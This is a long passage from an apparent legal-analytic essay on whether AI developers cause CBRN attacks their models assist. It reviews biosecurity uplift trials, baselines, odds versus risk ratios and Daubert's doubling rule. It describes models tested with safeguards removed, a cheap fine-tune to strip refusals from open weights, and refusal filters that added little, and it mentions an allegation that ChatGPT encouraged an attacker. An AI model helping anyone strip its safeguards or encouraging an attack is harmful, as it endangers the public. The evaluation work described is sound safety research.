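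| Rule | Books and websites | Other AI models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, paragraph (A) (vetoed) | If an ordinary person could reasonably get the information | Only models too small for the bill to cover |
| SB 53 and New York's amended act | If the information is there in a substantially similar form | None that is a foundation model |
| Reflection's assessment of Beam | Yes | Comparable open-weight models |
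| OpenAI's 2025 framework, for biological and chemical weapons | As of 2021 | As of 2021 |

Comparing the model with what was available on a fixed date is useful for deciding how careful to be before a release, because a company can't justify lower standards by pointing to the latest competitor. But it is a poor test of causation, because a court has to consider what the attacker could have used in the year of his attack. If a clear new textbook came out in 2024, a comparison with 2021 would count help that the book would have given as help from the model.

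### When every developer can point to the next

If the comparison includes rival models, each company can point to the others' models to reduce its own responsibility. In the invented example, suppose company A makes the rival model, which gives the attacker a 15% chance, and company B makes the 17% model. Without B's model, he would have used A's, so B added two percentage points. Without A's model, he would still have used B's, so A added none. Together the two companies raised his chance by 12 points over the manuals, but under this comparison they are responsible for only two. If a third company had a model as good as B's, no company would be responsible for any of the increase.

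The same thing can happen gradually. If ten models come out one after another, and each gives the attacker 1.13 times the chance of success that the previous best option gave him, his chance rises from 5% to 17%. Each company can truthfully report that its release made little difference. The rule on multiple sufficient causes probably wouldn't help his victims, because he used only one of the models and the others, like unread manuals, played no part in the attack.

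Defenders of the rival-model baseline can accept all this and still say that B did little harm. If B had kept its weights private, the attacker's chance would have been 15% instead of 17%. They can argue that B should not pay for the whole attack, because most of the danger already existed.

That is a serious argument, but a similar test score is not enough to support it. The attacker must also have been likely to find the rival model and able to run it and get past its refusals. The rival must also have been independent of B. If A had built its model by fine-tuning B's weights, it would have had nothing to release without B. A might also have published its weights only to keep up with B. In that case, both models might have stayed private if B had not released its own, and the manuals would be the right baseline.

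Rivals' behaviour also gives B a weaker defence on breach than on causation. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, a US appeals court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. B could therefore be careless even if every competitor did the same. Its victims would still have to show that its carelessness caused their harm.

If every company adopted OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer, no company could relax its safeguards below those of the least careful one, which would limit the damage. But all of them could gradually weaken theirs almost to that level.

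A legislature could instead compare each model with what was available on the day of its release. If A released first, A would be liable for the rise from 5% to 15% and B for the remaining two points of the 12-point increase. The first company to reach a dangerous level could no longer avoid liability by pointing out that others had caught up. But the attacker in this example used B's model, not A's, and tort law doesn't normally make a company pay for an attack in which its product played no part.

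## What controlled trials have measured

Once a company or a court has chosen a baseline, somebody must measure how well people do with it and how much better they do with a model. Testing the model alone doesn't show this. According to a post from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether such a model would enable a beginner to do laboratory work he could not otherwise do. The post's author helped run a large trial to find out.

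### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly divide them into groups called arms. One arm is allowed to use a model, while the control arm works without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Random assignment matters because the most motivated people might otherwise all choose the model, and the effect of their motivation would look like uplift from the model.

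No researcher can ask volunteers to build a weapon. The volunteers instead do a harmless task that needs similar skills, or write a plan that nobody carries out. The people who score the results don't know which arm each one came from, because a scorer who expects the model to help may mark its users generously. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe how staff at a trial of an Amazon model removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans before experts marked them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

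Researchers should also register one main measure of success before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever measure looks significant afterwards. Suppose a model has no effect, and they compare the arms on 20 unrelated measures. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by chance alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

An internet-only control arm now takes some work to set up, because researchers have to block both chatbots and the AI answers in search results. The resulting baseline excludes language models, which makes it close to the one in California's SB 53. It is less like the situation of a real attacker, who could usually have used another company's model.

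### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial that METR's post describes. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks formed a core series that was a harmless stand-in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

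The 76 people in the internet arm could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. They could read discussion forums but could not post, email or chat, so they could not ask an expert. The 77 people in the other arm had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers arranged for those models to run without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using models before the random assignment, so the course could not explain a difference between the arms.

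The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, so people with models succeeded slightly less often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

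*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet arm. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% versus 62.5%), though leaving out those who gave up makes that comparison less reliable. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner.

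Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of participants completed the step in the arm with models than in the internet arm. The exception was the final step of a core task in which participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. The models often recommended the wrong materials for that task. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm, but the two arms' requests were correct about equally often.

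Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without them came to think models would have helped more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so a different outcome for one or two people could change the result. If one more person with models and one fewer person without them had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

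The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet arm and 40% of the model arm would finish. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. On assumptions like these, about 75 people in each arm would have been enough.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success. It would have missed a tripling about one time in four. A company therefore can't cite the trial as proof that models add nothing.

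Whatever the exact risk ratio was, the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers. Of the 77 people who had those models, 73 failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical analysis. They estimated a risk ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% chance that models helped at all. They chose this method after the trial, which weakens it as evidence, but it draws on far more successes than the main measure does. Their conclusion that the benefit was probably modest seems right for those models and users.

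### The same month, a much larger effect

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), also published in February 2026, found substantial uplift. The 57 novices worked only at computers, answering hard biology questions or solving longer problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours.

Ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single long task. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4, so they were about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

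After statistical adjustment, novices answered about 5% of the questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with models. On one test of practical virology knowledge, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models averaged 22.2%, with only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On most of the tests, the best model on its own scored higher than the novices using models, so the novices evidently weren't getting all they could from the models, and a more practised user might have done better.

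On one test, a long virology problem, the internet arm outscored the arm with models, averaging 58% to 53%, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everybody the published paper that explained the method. They suggest that this removed most of the models' advantage, because people no longer had to find the right source, only to understand it.

This is the closest any of the trials comes to the $1,000 fine-tune, whose owner already had his manuals. It supports the company's case, since novices who had the key document gained nothing measurable from a model. But the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, some models refused to help, and the models were not given the paper. The last limitation would not apply to an attacker who trained a model on his manuals.

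### Why 4.16 does not mean four times as likely

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance of success means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

| | Internet alone | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 5% | 17% | 3.4 (risk ratio) |
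| Odds of a correct answer | 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053 | 17 ÷ 83 = 0.205 | 3.9 (odds ratio) |

The odds ratio in the table is below 4.16 because the published percentages are rounded. In terms of probability, the novices were about 3.4 times as likely to be right.

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are close here because correct answers were rare, but they move apart as success becomes more common. If a model raises someone's chance of success from 50% to 80%, the risk ratio is 1.6, but the odds rise from 1 to 4, so the odds ratio is 4. An expert witness who told a jury that this model had made success four times as likely would be badly wrong. Estimating the chance that a model was decisive in a single attack requires the risk ratio.

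Journalists rarely specify whether a figure is an odds ratio or a risk ratio. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. According to the article, non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure with models than with the internet alone. If that is an odds ratio and a fair number of the control group succeeded, the risk ratio could be much lower.

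### Ten people at Los Alamos

The computer study measured what people could find out, but an attacker also needs hands-on skill. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this skill with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Los Alamos says OpenAI provided the models.

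Ten people attempted a common, harmless three-day procedure, five with the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one without it. That is a risk ratio of 3, but the difference could easily be luck. If the same four people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the group with the model 26% of the time.

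People who failed could try again, and four of the five with the model succeeded within two attempts. The result for the other arm is unclear because Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person in it succeeded, which would make two of five, but give the total as three of five.

Experts in the room also helped participants in both arms who got stuck. This kept the pilot moving but made it harder to tell how much the model had helped. Participants without the model may have benefited more from the experts, which would have narrowed the gap between the arms.

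Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to reach statistical significance in studies like this, because people differ too much and the trials are too small. They would prefer a detailed record of where people get stuck and how the model helps or misleads them. In their early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

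Detailed observation of participants would be useful in court, where the question is how a model helped one person, but it can't replace a control arm. An observer can describe how a participant overcame an obstacle with a model's advice without knowing whether he could also have overcome it with a search engine.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without a model, because a trial can't show much uplift if most of the control arm can do the task. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, with a core sequence so hard that almost nobody in either arm finished it.

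### Earlier trials and the plans they measured

The first controlled trials tested written plans and mostly found little. Gupta and colleagues summarise several of them, all from before 2026:

| Trial | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planned a biological attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Answered questions about biological threats | At most mild uplift, not significant |
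| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed tasks on weapons of mass destruction | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people in each group | Planned how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the control result with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |

The RAND and OpenAI results are now mainly of historical interest, because RAND, an American research institute, used models from the summer of 2023 and OpenAI tested GPT-4. They showed that such trials were feasible, and that a model could produce alarming text without improving anyone's plan by much.

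The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules.

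The 2.53 figure compares scores and is not a risk ratio or an odds ratio. A plan that scores 50 out of 100 isn't twice as likely to work as one that scores 25, and both may contain a mistake that makes them useless.

### Trials with 2026 models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial that showed the gap between scoring well and writing a protocol that would work. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had the newer Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

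People using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than people in the internet arm. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. But nobody in any arm wrote a complete protocol, and the best one written with either model still had two critical failures. If success means a protocol that would work, the success rate was zero in every arm, so no risk ratio can be calculated. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

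An attacker might find and correct two mistakes more easily than seven, so the improvement may well matter, but the trial can't show how much. Such averages are also unsteady. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in the work instead of three.

Trials with a control arm may become rarer as models improve. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. It already treats its recent models as if they could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and applies safeguards to the models on that basis.

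Once a company has put the strongest safeguards on a model, measuring exactly how dangerous the model is adds little to safety. Without that measurement, though, a court has less evidence. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate how much the model had helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist rated it 0.

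In a separate exercise, Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled in using models and asked them to plan a defence against a crop disease. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. None of them tried it without one, and the changing opinions in Active Site's trial suggest that people are poor judges of how much a model has helped them.

### A threshold fixed in advance

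Gupta and colleagues offer a way to turn a trial's results into a yes-or-no decision. Their trial, reported in July 2026, had 527 people with a little relevant education write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. In each field, one group used only a search engine, and another had an unreleased Amazon model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second.

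Before the trial, the researchers set a threshold for "material uplift", a loose term in companies' safety rules. The improvement in a measure of plan quality had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's scale, for both new and revised plans.

Only radiological plans met this definition. Biological plans, the subject of most earlier trials, were the least concerning. Amazon then trained the model against the uses that had caused the problem and updated its content filter. With these protections, the model no longer crossed the threshold when the researchers retested it.

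The trial also measured the quality of the model's help separately from the difference it made. Experts judged the instruction behind 69% of the chemical plans to be at expert level or better, yet the plans did not show material uplift. People with a search engine apparently did nearly as well on the measures that counted toward uplift. A law that refers to "expert-level assistance", as SB 53 does, could therefore cover a model that shows no material uplift when tested.

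Some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra time rather than the model. The people who revised them had another four hours as well as the model, and no group spent a second day revising without it. The requirement that new plans also improve gives some protection against this, since people who wrote new plans with the model had no extra day.

The 10% threshold is a reasonable convention for deciding whether to release a model, but a court could not use it to decide liability, because a model that barely improves the average plan may still have determined whether a particular attacker succeeded.

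### How volunteers differ from attackers

Active Site paid its volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. They had 156 hours in the laboratory and promised not to study at home, while Amazon's participants had six hours to write a plan. Someone who has decided to kill people may work much harder and for much longer. More time would help an attacker with or without a model, so it could raise or lower the ratio between the two arms. An obsessive attacker might eventually learn from textbooks what he could have learned from a model in a week, or he might use a model's early help to reach stages the volunteers never reached.

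Skill in using models also varies. Some participants in Active Site's trial barely used them, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. An attacker who had spent months learning how to question a model might get more help from it. The evidence for this is mixed. The heaviest users in the trial were no more likely to succeed at cell culture than the lightest, but models alone outperformed the novices using them in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the novices could have gotten more help from the models.

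Active Site also gave everybody a working laboratory, while an attacker has to find equipment and materials without attracting attention. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has a 20% chance of getting what he needs. If he gets it, his chance of completing the work is 5% without a model and 10% with one. The model then raises his overall chance from 1% to 2%, a risk ratio of 2, which is the same ratio a trial that supplied the laboratory would find. But if the model also raises his chance of getting the materials to 30%, his overall chance with it is 3% and the true ratio is 3. The trial would have missed part of the uplift, even though it greatly overstated his chance of success.

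Hands-on skill is probably the main reason the laboratory trial and the computer study had such different results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing figures from such different kinds of study. It also cites a later analysis arguing that researchers have exaggerated the importance of skills that can be learned only by practice. If that is right, the laboratory results will soon be out of date.

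More uplift in a trial does not mean proportionally more harm. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Most novices who could do the lab work would never want to carry out an attack, and an attack has other stages that can fail.

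### How long a result stays useful

Active Site describes its trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Reflection's trial of Beam compared two models and had no internet-only arm, but Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models. Until results for newer models appear, the 2025 trial is the best evidence about hands-on work, but it can't show that current models give little help.

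A trial of mid-2025 models may still be the right evidence in a lawsuit if the attacker used one of them, because a trial of later models would exaggerate the help he had. The weights of an open-weight model don't change after release, so an old trial of those weights keeps some of its value for years. But the software around the weights and people's skill in using them do change, so an attacker in 2028 could get more out of 2025 weights than any volunteer did in 2025.

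### Safeguards on or off

Active Site had the safety classifiers switched off, and Anthropic removed its models' safeguards for its planning and protocol trials. These trials therefore measure how much a model can help someone who has got past its protections. They are relevant to the $1,000 fine-tune, since the attacker may have paid only to remove refusals, but they don't measure what an ordinary customer could get. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners. The same trial could give different results for the two.

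Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants using models gave no sign of trouble with them. This is limited evidence against the safeguards, because participants who didn't mention a problem may not have been asked about it, and test questions may look more innocent than an attacker's requests. Still, the safeguards did not prevent a large improvement in accuracy.

The share of dangerous requests a model refuses, which companies often report, is a poor substitute for a trial. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, points out that this refusal rate doesn't show what information remains in the answers that get through or which safeguard stopped the others. In one of his tests, almost all of the apparent success of two added filters at separating risky biology questions from harmless ones came from Claude Opus, which had already refused the risky questions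 far more often. The filters themselves added nothing or made the separation slightly worse.

Mahato also tried using other AI models to judge how much dangerous content was left in the answers, but none met the reliability standard he had set in advance. He stresses that he measured uplift as a change in test scores and has no evidence about what people could do with the answers.

Victims who say a company's safeguards were too weak need a different kind of trial from these, with one group using the model as released and another using the same model with better safeguards. For an open-weight model, both groups would also need $1,000 and permission to try removing the safeguards.

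## From an average effect to the cause of one attack

An experiment measures how a model changes the success rate of a group, but victims sue over a single attack. They must prove their case on the balance of probabilities, which means showing a better than 50% chance that the attack would have failed without the model. Courts have dealt with the same problem for decades in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals. A study can show that a chemical made a disease more common without showing which patients would otherwise have stayed healthy.

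### The doubling rule

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), two children born with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. About one in 1,000 babies has such a defect even without exposure to the drug. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying California law, held that the children needed evidence that more than two in 1,000 babies exposed to it had such defects.

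If the rate had been three per 1,000, Bendectin would have accounted for two of every three defects in exposed babies, so it would probably have caused any particular exposed child's defect. At 1.5 per 1,000, it would have accounted for only one in three. None of the children's statistical experts claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk, and the children lost the case.

The first edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges, gave the same threshold in 1994. Defence lawyers quickly took it up, according to Tortini, a defence lawyer's blog. In a later California case over the diabetes drug Actos, which Tortini quotes, the court wrote that statistics offered to prove what made one person ill must show a relative risk above 2.0 to be "useful" to the jury. (Relative risk is another name for the risk ratio.)

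The *Daubert* judges admitted that this rule would produce some unjust results. If a drug multiplies a risk by 1.9, it causes 47% of the cases among its users, but no user who falls ill can win on the statistics. If it multiplies the risk by 2.1, every user who falls ill can win, including the 48% who would have fallen ill anyway. Likewise, if a model multiplied every attacker's chance of success by 1.9, its developer might never pay damages for any of the attacks the model made possible.

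One alternative is to pay every victim a share of their loss. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) discusses a proposal by Orrin Hatch, then a US senator, to multiply a victim's loss by the fraction of cases attributable to the exposure. A developer whose model had a 30% chance of being decisive in an attack that caused $500 million in losses would owe $150 million. But the shares for different causes can add up to more than the loss. Some people develop lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos, and those cases count in full toward the share for each cause. An attack that needed both a model and a hired chemist would be counted twice in the same way.

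### Why the formula gives a minimum

Let p1 be the chance of success with the model and p0 the chance without it. The probability of causation is the chance that an attack which succeeded with the model would have failed without it:

probability of causation ≥ (p1 − p0) ÷ p1 = 1 − (1 ÷ risk ratio)

When the risk ratio is 2, the right-hand side is 50%, which is where the doubling rule comes from.

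*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) calls this quantity the probability of necessity and shows that the formula gives a minimum for it as long as there is no confounding. This means that people with the model must not differ from people without it in some other way that affects their success. Random assignment meets this condition within a trial.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 attackers had the success rates from Zhang and colleagues' computer study, 5% without models and 17% with them. Seventeen would succeed with the model, and five would have succeeded without it. If those five are all among the 17, the other 12 succeeded only because of the model, which is about 71% of the successful attackers.

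But the model may also have ruined some attacks. Suppose two of the five attackers who could succeed with a search engine would fail with the model because it gave them bad advice. Then only three of the 17 successful attackers could have succeeded without the model, so it was decisive for the other 14, or 82%. If it ruined all five attacks, it was decisive for all 17.

The formula is exact only if the model never causes an attack to fail that would have succeeded without it. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is doubtful for AI, since models in Active Site's laboratory trial often recommended the wrong materials. The true figure is probably somewhat above the minimum, which helps the victims' case.

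It also means that the *Daubert* court went too far when it wrote that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". If p0 is 10% and p1 is 17%, the relative risk is 1.7, but the probability of causation could be anywhere from 41% to 100%. Tian and Pearl therefore call the doubling rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not". Such a wide range alone isn't enough for victims to win, though, because they have the burden of proof.

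### What the trials would imply

| Result | Without models | With models | Risk ratio | Minimum probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all questions | 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues, test on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 75% |
| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0% |
| Hong and colleagues, estimate for a typical laboratory task | – | – | 1.42 | 30% |

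An attack that mainly required finding and understanding information would be more like the first two rows, and one that mainly required laboratory work would be more like the last two. No row measures attacks, so an expert witness would have to justify using the row they chose.

The estimates are also uncertain. Hong and colleagues give a range of 0.74 to 2.62 for the ratio in the last row, so the minimum could be from zero to 62%. The novices in the first row did better with models by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate without models was 5%, the minimum is about 59% even at the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' range.

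Putting Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio of 4.16 into the formula by mistake would give 76% instead of 71%. That error wouldn't change the verdict, but a similar one could. If a model raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the minimum is 37.5%, but using the odds ratio would give 75%.

The choice of baseline can change the verdict too. If a rival model would have given the attacker a 15% chance instead of the 5% he had with the internet alone, the minimum drops from 71% to 12%.

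### When the model makes an attack cheaper

The same reasoning works when a model makes an attack cheaper without changing the method. In an invented example, an attack costs $1 million without a model, and anyone who can afford it succeeds. Attackers' budgets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10,000 to $10 million, so a third of attackers have $10,000 to $100,000, a third have $100,000 to $1 million, and a third have $1 million to $10 million.

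Without the model, only the richest third of would-be attackers can afford an attack. If the model cuts the cost to $100,000, the middle third can afford one too. Half of the successful attackers would then have needed the model, and the other half could have paid the full price.

| Cost with the model | Share of attackers who can afford it | Risk ratio | Successful attacks in which the model was decisive |
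|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (half) | 43% | 1.3 | 23% |
| $100,000 (a tenth) | 67% | 2 | 50% |
| $10,000 (a hundredth) | 100% | 3 | 67% |

On these assumptions, even a tenfold saving falls just short, because victims must show a probability of causation above 50%. The table roughly supports the view of the SB 1047 supporter who thought that halving the cost of a bioweapon would probably not count but a hundredfold cut would.

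The result depends heavily on how many attackers are rich. If ten times as many attackers had $100,000 to $1 million as had more than $1 million, a tenfold saving would be decisive in 91% of successful attacks. Real budgets are probably skewed in this direction, since few people have millions of dollars to spend on a crime. A court that had the attacker's bank records wouldn't need to estimate the budget from a distribution.

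### Attackers who differ from the volunteers

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, an article on causal reasoning in health research, explains that a group's figure applies to an individual if he is like someone picked at random from that group. An attacker may not be much like a paid study volunteer. In a hypothetical case, a model raises a trained virologist's chance of success from 60% to 68% and a beginner's from 0.5% to 5%. If the attack succeeds, the probability that it needed the model is at least 12% for the virologist and at least 90% for the beginner, so an average over both would be wrong for each.

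Attackers who choose to use a model can also differ from those who don't. Tian and Pearl illustrate this problem with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 without it, so the formula suggests a 12.5% chance that the drug killed him. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users.

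The trial implies that 1.4% of those 2,000 patients, or 28, would have died if none had taken the drug. Among the non-users, 28 died, which accounts for every death expected without the drug. The two users who died would therefore have lived without it, and the probability that the drug killed Mr A is 100%. The trial gave the wrong answer because patients who were going to die anyway had avoided the drug, so those who chose it were unlike the average volunteer.

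Something similar could happen with AI. An experiment will understate the probability of causation if skilled attackers don't bother with models, because the remaining users will be the people who need them most. It will overstate that probability if skilled attackers are the keenest users. To run Tian and Pearl's calculation, an expert would need to know how many people attempted such attacks with and without models, including those who failed. Police might have usable figures for online fraud, but are unlikely to have them for bioweapons.

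Statisticians have since improved the method. In *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, Kuroki (2012) narrows the bounds by using measured facts about the people in a study, which in an AI trial could include their education. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) proved a single theorem that gives the tightest possible bounds for any number of treatments and outcomes. An expert could use it to compare manuals, a rival model and the attacker's model together, and to include partial success as an outcome. The obstacle now is a lack of data.

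Victims can use facts about the attacker to satisfy the doubling rule even when the average effect is too small. The *Daubert* judges gave the example of a study in which smoking multiplies the risk of a birth defect by 1.5. A claimant who smokes but doesn't drink might compare non-drinkers who smoke with non-drinkers who don't, and find a ratio above 2. The children in *Daubert* had not tried to show how they differed from the people in the studies, so the studies had to "stand or fall on their own".

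Victims of an AI-assisted attack might similarly argue that the attacker had no scientific training and so gained more than the average volunteer. The laboratory trial doesn't yet support this argument. In the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the benefit depended on participants' experience with biology, experience with language models or scores on a reasoning test. But with only 153 participants, they could easily have missed such a difference.

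### Attacks that the model prompted

In a trial, everyone attempts the task because researchers pay them to. A real attacker might have started only because a model made the work look feasible, or because it encouraged him, as Joshi alleges ChatGPT did.

Suppose 10% of people like him would attempt an attack without the model and 30% would with it. If 5% of attempts succeed without the model and 17% with it, the overall chances of a successful attack are 0.5% and 5.1%. The risk ratio is about 10, so the minimum probability of causation is 90%, compared with 71% if he would have tried even without the model.

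The model might be the probable cause of an attack without making anyone more capable, if it led more people to try. Suppose it tripled the number of attempts, and 17% succeeded with or without it. A trial would find no uplift, but the model would still have tripled the number of successful attacks, so the probability that it caused a given one would be at least 67%. The company's best reply would be evidence that the attacker had already decided to attack before using the model. If he had rented a workshop and bought equipment before his first conversation with it, the trial's ratio of success rates would be the better guide.

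### Attacks that were coming anyway

A model may also cause an attack to happen earlier than it otherwise would have. Greenland and Robins show how poorly averages account for this. In their example, 24 former soldiers develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test, compared with 18 had they not been exposed. The formula gives 6 ÷ 24, or 25%.

Perhaps the radiation gave six men a disease they would otherwise have escaped and did nothing to the other 18, in which case 25% is right. Or perhaps it made all 24 men fall ill five years early. Without it, 18 of them would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, and the other six just afterwards. In that case the radiation harmed all 24, and the figure is 100%. Both explanations fit the same numbers, and a bigger study would not show which is correct.

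A trial's result also depends on its deadline. Suppose every attacker would need 12 months with manuals and eight with a model. Only those with the model would succeed in a nine-month trial, but everyone would succeed in a 13-month trial, which would therefore show no effect on success rates. People with models finished the cell culture task sooner in Active Site's eight-week trial, so some of the difference in success rates may have been a difference in speed.

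Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) argues in reply to such objections that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for each period after exposure. That would help in the example with the two deadlines, because the success rates at nine and 13 months would reveal the delay. It would not settle the soldiers' case, because group figures do not show which individuals would have fallen ill later. Tortini adds that even if the objections are sound, the burden of proof stays with whoever offers the statistics.

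In law, the model may count as a cause of the attack even if it only made the attack happen sooner. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* reports that courts count something as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. In Greenland and Robins' example, a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench was killed by the machine gun. The company could still argue that it owes damages only for the harm of the attack coming sooner.

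That argument is weaker when the later attack would have hurt different people. If a model lets a bomber strike a railway station in March instead of the following January, most of the people he injures would not have been there in January, so they would have escaped injury without the model. The argument is stronger for an attack on a city's water supply, which would have reached many of the same households on either date.

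### Evidence about one attacker

The judges in *Daubert* needed statistics because nobody knew how most birth defects occur. Investigators can often reconstruct an attack step by step, so a court should have less need for statistics on average effects. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*, an article on negligence cases, calls arguments from increased risk a last resort and rejects the idea that a claimant always needs a relative risk above 2.

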